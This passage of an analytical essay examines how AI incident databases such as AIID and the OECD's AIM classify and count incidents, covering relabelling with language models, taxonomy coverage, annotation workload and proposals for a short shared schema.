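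The OECD chose to recode instead. AIM switched from older machine-learning techniques to language models in November 2024, and the OECD says it is relabelling earlier incidents and hazards with the new method. Unlike a ratio, relabelling corrects individual entries as well as totals. The OECD still described the work as under way in December 2026, so a chart that includes data from before and after November 2024 may still combine two methods.

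As the OECD describes it, the relabelling covers events that AIM had already collected. It would remove mistaken entries but would not find events that the old method missed. Suppose 400 real incidents occur every month. The old method finds 200 of them and adds 50 mistakes, and the new method finds 320. After relabelling, the chart shows 200 incidents a month before the switch and 320 after it, a 60% rise even though the number of real incidents stayed the same. To avoid this, the OECD would have to run the new method on the old news articles that AIM rejected, or at least on a sample of them.

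One reason Mylius gives for classifying incidents with language models is that they can reclassify every report in AIID when a taxonomy changes, which would take human annotators years. But replacing the model can shift the totals even if the taxonomy stays the same. Mylius's spot checks suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a person's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents, and another model might err in the other direction. The MIT tracker's operators should therefore treat a new model like a new revision of the ICD, and publish how the old and new models label the same incidents.

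Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024 that AIID would harmonize its "issues" with the OECD's "hazards", which they expected to become the dominant term. Two years later, AIID's editorial guide still used "issue". Changing only the name would make matters worse, because AIID counts near misses as incidents, not issues. A researcher who then added the two databases' hazards together would leave out every near miss in AIID. Before renaming, the editors would have to mark the existing incidents in which no harm occurred.

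The *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) sets out what the AI Incident Database (AIID) now expects of new taxonomies. AIID asks for definitions clear enough to settle disputes and a unique identifier for each category. It prefers taxonomies from organizations that will maintain them and keep applying them to new incidents, and ideally each taxonomy would map onto the others. These requests are sensible, and the identifiers would help with later revisions, as ICD-11's do.

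The policy does not ask for residual categories, a test of agreement between coders, or double coding when a taxonomy changes. It does expect categories to "map meaningfully to existing AIID incidents or hazards". This would keep out purely speculative lists, but a strict editor could also use it to reject an AI equivalent of the smallpox code.

### One taxonomy or several

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has supported several taxonomies from the start. *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* (McGregor, 2021), which introduced CSET's taxonomy, argued that reasonable people will have good reasons to classify the same incident differently. AIID's *List of taxonomies* names three that it now applies: a later version of CSET's, GMF and MIT's. An engineer looking for failures of translation software needs different categories from an official counting injuries, and a compromise between the two sets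 would not serve either of them.

*Standardised schema and taxonomy* argues for more uniformity. It compares the fields in AIID and AIAAIC and finds them incompatible. For example, AIAAIC had no field for the people affected, and AIID had none for the sector or the system's purpose, so the two databases can't be combined on any of these facts. The paper proposes a common set of fields for every database, with a more specialized taxonomy for telecoms, energy and similar infrastructure. This is closer to WHO's arrangement than to a single taxonomy for everyone.

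Coverage is the strongest reason for concern, though the finding by Sidhu and colleagues that no taxonomy covers the whole database needs some qualification. According to McGregor, CSET applied the 2021 version of its taxonomy to every incident then in the database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that software has classified all of AIID's incidents under the MIT taxonomies. Its *How is AI harming us?* puts the number at 1,600 but adds that nobody has completed a systematic validation study. So software applied the only taxonomies that come close to covering today's database, and people have barely checked the results.

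GMF could not cover all of AIID even with unlimited staff, because it describes technical failures and many incidents involve none. For example, a scammer's voice-cloning tool may work perfectly. Paeth and colleagues accept that GMF need not apply to such cases, but misuse now makes up most new incidents, so the share of AIID that GMF can describe is shrinking.

The problem with CSET's later version was instead its slow pace. Two annotators independently classified each incident, using more than 50 fields. CSET reports that they covered nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, or about 12 a month, and then stopped. AIID has recently been adding about 60 incidents a month. At CSET's pace, it would take five such teams to keep up with new incidents, and more to clear the backlog.

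Several taxonomies can coexist without much trouble if one of them is short enough to apply to every incident. Five or six fields, each with separate options for "other" and "unknown", would take an editor a few minutes to fill in after reading the reports. AIID's editors should do this when they admit an incident, because a taxonomy that depends on an outside team will no longer be applied once that team stops working on it.
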